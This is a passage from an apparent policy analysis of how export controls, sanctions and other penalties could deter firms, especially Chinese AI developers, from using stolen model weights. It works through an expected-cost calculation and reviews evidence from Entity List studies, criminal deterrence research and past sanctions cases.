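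All these quantities are measured relative to what would happen if the firm refused the stolen model. If the firm could download a free model that is almost as good, it gains only the difference between the two. If it expects to lose its chip suppliers anyway, the threat of losing them gives it little reason to refuse. Likewise, p should include only the extra risk that comes from using the stolen model. This matters for the Entity List because the United States has added more than 1,300 Chinese firms to it since 2013 (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*), and few of those listings had anything to do with theft.

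### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a stolen model is worth $500 million to a firm and the penalty would cost it $2 billion. (These figures are invented.) The firm breaks even if p, the chance that it ends up being penalized, is 25 percent. If the chances of detection, proof and imposition are 50, 50 and 30 percent, p is 7.5 percent. The expected loss is $150 million, so the firm goes ahead.

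| Situation | Break-even p | Actual p | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 25% | 7.5% | $150 million | Uses the model |
| Penalty certain once use is proved | 25% | 25% | $500 million | Exactly at break-even |
| Detection and proof certain, imposition still 30% | 25% | 30% | $600 million | Refuses |
| State covers half the loss | 50% | 7.5% | $75 million | Uses the model |
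| Loss comes three years later, discounted at 10% a year | 33% | 7.5% | $113 million | Uses the model |

The chance of imposition is the lowest of the three chances, so it is the most useful to raise. But even if a penalty were certain to follow proof, the firm would only break even, and a small subsidy or a short delay would make using the model profitable again.

A delayed penalty deters less because the firm can invest the money in the meantime. If the loss comes after t years and the firm could earn a return of r a year, the condition becomes p × L ÷ (1 + r)^t > G. For a start-up short of cash, r might be 20 percent, and a three-year delay would then raise the break-even probability to 43 percent. A fast penalty can also reduce the gain. If the $500 million would come in evenly over two years, a penalty that stopped the firm using the model after six months would leave it with only $125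 million, and the break-even probability would fall to about 21 percent.

A threatened penalty deters theft less if innocent firms also risk being penalized. If a similar firm that stole nothing had a 5 percent chance of the same penalty, using the stolen model would raise the chance of being penalized by only 2.5 percentage points, adding $50 million in expected losses.

A small penalty may fail to deter even if it is certain. Sinovel paid only about 11 percent of the loss it caused, so if its gain was close to that loss, it would have profited even if it had known from the start that it would be convicted.

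Nobody has reliable estimates of these chances for stolen AI models, so the calculation is more useful for finding which number would have to change to deter a firm than for predicting what a particular firm will do.

### What a listing costs

The evidence on L is better, at least for the Entity List. Albertson and colleagues compared listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones using financial data from 2012 to 2024. They found that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so the typical listed firm shrank but stayed in business.

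A firm's owners lose less than the fall in its revenue. If a firm with $1 billion in annual revenue and a 10 percent profit margin lost 58 percent of its revenue, and its margin stayed the same, its profit would fall by $58 million a year. Even a permanent loss of that size would be worth only about $580 million today at an interest rate of 10 percent. To deter this firm from taking a $500 million model, the chance of a listing would have to be above 86 percent.

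The estimates are averages, and a firm that buys little from the United States would lose less. Albertson and colleagues could not tell whether listed firms had moved business to new companies. If some firms did, the true losses would be smaller than estimated.

Governments cover part of a penalised firm's loss. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, studied Chinese firms from 2015 to 2022 and found that the listed firms under the stricter licence policy received more government support afterwards. Listed firms' total assets still fell, so the support evidently didn't cover the whole loss. The 50 percent in the example above is a guess, and the real share probably varies a lot between firms.

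Some of the support may go into research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listed firms' research spending, relative to their size, rose by 16.58 percent the next year, partly because of subsidies, and that the effect was stronger in state-owned firms. But the extra spending produced little or no additional innovation, and Hayakawa and Yang suspect that such ratios rise mainly because the firms shrink.

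### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size, but people don't seem to respond that way. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

Nagin gives most weight to five studies of imprisonment. In a randomised trial, people with unpaid fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of even a short time in jail. In California, people who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than a comparable group who did not. The other three studies found no clear effect from heavier sentences. In one of them, young men who reached the age of adult punishment thought they were 5.2 percentage points more likely to go to jail for stealing a car, but the amount of crime they reported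 committing showed no convincing change.

Nagin accepts that a penalty has to be severe enough to be unpleasant, but making an already long prison sentence longer seems to add very little deterrence.

A penalty can't cost a company more than the company is worth. If the chance of being penalized is 7.5 percent and the gain is $500 million, the penalty would have to cost nearly $7 billion to deter the firm. A firm worth $2 billion could not lose that much, so officials would have to raise the chance of a penalty instead.

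Certainty may also matter because being caught does harm apart from the penalty. Nagin notes that people who are arrested can lose friends and social standing, whatever the sentence. Similarly, customers and investors might leave a firm as soon as a good test showed that its model was stolen, though some customers might not care.

The evidence on the speed of punishment is weaker. NSI's (2024) review of deterrence research ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Nagin is more cautious about speed, because it is hard to measure and because some people would rather get an unpleasant punishment over with. The second reason doesn't apply to fines, which anyone would prefer to pay later, or to most trade penalties, which are mainly a loss of money.

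All this research is about individuals, most of whom faced prison. Research on companies is much less conclusive. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 eligible studies of legal and other measures to prevent corporate crime. Punishment tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and less rigorous studies were more likely to find an effect.

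*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis of 58 studies, covered new laws, punishments and regulatory policy such as inspections. Only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies when used alone, and the results varied between types of study. This fits the idea that companies respond to the risk of being found out, but inspections also teach companies the rules. Neither review is direct evidence about a foreign developer that is offered stolen weights.

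### Threats and imposed sanctions

Research on economic sanctions suggests that threats often work without being carried out. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases in which governments threatened or imposed sanctions on another country. In 567 of them, the government never carried out its threat.

If a negotiated settlement counts as a success, 262 cases succeeded at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions began. The success rates are then about 46 percent for cases that ended at the threat stage and 37 percent for those that went on to sanctions.

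Governments that mean to resist are more likely to end up under sanctions, so sanctions were imposed in harder cases. Their record therefore doesn't show that officials should threaten and never act. The success rates also depend heavily on how success is defined. If only full or partial surrender counts, the total number of successes falls from 576 to 384.

Two other limits matter more for stolen AI models. The threats targeted countries rather than firms, and almost half the cases were trade disputes. Morgan and colleagues also left out standing threats against countries that never broke the rule in question, because including them would have made threats look far too successful. Their figures therefore mostly measure whether a threat can stop something that is already happening, which is closer to making Moonshot give up distillation than to making a firm refuse stolen weights.

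A better comparison for firms is a US threat to foreign banks. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order allowing sanctions on banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* cites reports that banks in Turkey, China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia began delaying or refusing payments connected with Russia. They did so before the United States penalised any bank under the order, according to Clyde & Co's *The U.S. Expands Secondary Sanctions Regime to Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024).

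Experts quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Chinese banks curb Russia transactions with eye on global financial markets* said the banks cut back on Russian transactions because they feared losing access to the dollar. This is probably the clearest case of a threat of US sanctions changing what Chinese companies did. But the choice was easy for the banks, because they were risking their international business for the fees on some Russian payments, whereas a stolen AI model could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

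The Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, kept handling Iranian payments despite a similar American threat in 2011. The United States cut it off from American banks the next year, but it remained in business. Koning (2024) explains that a bank with little American business may be able to withstand this.

### Which penalty would hurt which firm

The best penalty to threaten depends on what the firm would miss and how likely officials are to take it away.

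| Kind of firm | Most damaging penalty | Main weakness of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| State-funded newcomer | Loss of suppliers while it is still building | The state may cover the loss |
| Exporter with Western customers | Blocking sanctions, or an import ban if it sells goods | Officials may not want to penalise an important firm |
| AI developer that needs foreign chips and cloud computing | Loss of rented computing power | The Entity List normally leaves rental untouched |
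| Firm already blacklisted | Blocking sanctions, if it still has foreign business | It has less left to lose |
| Company in the United States or an allied country | Court judgments and prosecution of its managers | It may not know that the model is stolen |

**A state-funded newcomer** is most vulnerable to losing its suppliers while it is still building, as Jinhua did, but a firm that only had to run a stolen model might not need them. If the state covered all but $400 million of the loss in the example, the penalty would not deter the firm even if it were certain.

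An exporter can lose customers, bank accounts and foreign assets that its government can't easily replace. An import ban may be enough to deter an exporter that sells goods to Americans, but blocking sanctions are harder to avoid and also cover online services.

As with Rusal, officials may hesitate to penalise an important exporter. Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia?* explains that sanctions on major Chinese banks could leave American companies unable to pay Chinese factories and would raise prices for American consumers. A mid-sized exporter whose products others could supply might therefore be easier to deter than a giant because the threat is more believable, even though the smaller firm has less to lose in dollars.

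**An AI developer that relies on foreign computing power** would find that power hard to replace. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 which estimated that the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 percent. The article proposes barring American cloud companies from providing computing power for training to developers on the Entity List. This would be a much more serious threat than a listing alone. But listed Chinese technology companies have sometimes set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and a cloud company might not recognise them.

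The chip rule of November 2026 has already weakened this threat considerably, because it applies whether or not a developer copies anyone's model. If developers could get licences by documenting where their models came from, they would have something to lose by using stolen weights. But this would also let some Chinese developers have more computing power than the US government now wants.

A firm that is already blacklisted has the least reason to respond to another threat. Suppose a firm could lose $2 billion in total, and its listing has already cost it $1.5 billion. A further penalty could cost it only the remaining $500 million. The stolen model is worth the same amount, so even a certain penalty would only cancel the gain. Zhipu has been in roughly this position since January 2025, although it still has investors in Hong Kong and customers abroad who might leave if the United States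 blocked it.

The remaining leverage over Zhipu is mostly the prospect of removal from the Entity List. If Zhipu believed that it could get off the list by proving that its models were its own, it would lose that chance by using a stolen one. The Commerce Department would have to state the conditions for removal and keep to them. Jinhua's experience is discouraging, because it stayed on the list after it was acquitted.

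**A company in the United States or an allied country** is the easiest to deter. Courts can demand its model weights and training records, seize its assets and, in a criminal case, send its managers to prison. This raises all three chances in the calculation. The company also can't count on a government to cover its losses, and its managers have more to lose personally than those of a firm in China.

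Exposure to American courts and customers doesn't guarantee that a threatened penalty will deter a firm, as UMC's case shows. Simpson and colleagues note that companies that break the law are usually unlikely to be caught, and that fines are often smaller than the harm done. The threat also can't deter a company that doesn't know its model is stolen, so a specific warning from the model's owner may be a better deterrent than a heavier fine.

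### Objections to the calculation

Firms may not weigh the penalty against the expected gain. An engineer might use stolen weights to meet a deadline without telling anyone, and a chief executive might assume that the firm will never be caught. The person who decides to use the stolen technology may also get a bonus if the product succeeds and leave before the firm pays the penalty.

The formula assumes that decision-makers become more careful as the risk grows, as the banks that refused Russian payments did, not that they work out p to the nearest percent. Because deterrence depends on what people believe, a secret improvement in detection would deter nobody. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts the Treasury secretary's statement in July 2026 that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. If Chinese developers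 believed that, they would think detection more likely, whether or not the government could prove anything. Personal penalties, such as PAIPA's freeze on executives' assets, may be more effective at deterring managers who ignore the firm's losses.

Another objection is that a government may give a firm a stolen model or order it to use one. The firm's profits then matter little, and the threat has to sway the government. This can work. The 2015 agreement on hacking followed a threat against Chinese companies, to which the Chinese government responded. But a government may value a model for its army or intelligence services, and it can spread the cost of a penalty over a whole economy. If it won't give way, officials can still threaten the foreign companies that would host the model or buy services based on it.

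Some advocates of penalties, including Just Security, worry that using the harshest ones too soon would give up leverage. Zhipu's case shows that they are right about the firms being punished.

However, penalising one firm can make later threats against others more believable. *Why Reputation Matters for Sanctions?* summarises Timothy Peterson's study of American sanctions threats from 1971 to 2000. Countries were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down from a threat against another country, and more likely if it had recently imposed sanctions on one. The delay in listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms may therefore have weakened threats against firms outside that group.

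In the example, suppose that punishing one firm convinced the others that their chance of being penalized was 60 percent instead of 30. Their expected loss would double to $300 million. That is still too little to deter a firm that stood to gain $500 million, but it would deter firms that stood to gain less than $300 million. A sensible compromise might be to act quickly against one firm where the evidence is strong, begin with a penalty that leaves room for a harsher one, and say exactly what would end it. But a mild first penalty could convince other firms that they could bear the penalty.

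The hardest objection to answer is that a model might be worth more to a firm than any penalty could take away. If the gain (G) is $3 billion and the loss (L) is $2 billion, even certain punishment won't deter the firm. The New York Times (2022) noted that the threat of sanctions had not stopped Russia from invading Ukraine, and that whether sanctions work depends partly on how important the goal is to the target.

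Most stolen models probably wouldn't be worth that much. The owner still has the original and will usually replace it with something better, so the thief catches up for a while but doesn't take the lead. Fedasiuk argues that Chinese developers do serious research of their own and that ending distillation would slow them but not stop them. If so, distillation is worth less to them than many people in Washington assume, and a moderate penalty might be enough to make them give it up.

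A complete set of weights could be worth far more, especially if the model could do much of the work of developing its successors. A firm or government that expected a lasting advantage from such a model might accept any available penalty. The owner would then have to rely on preventing the theft, and governments would have to rely on limiting the chips available to run the weights.
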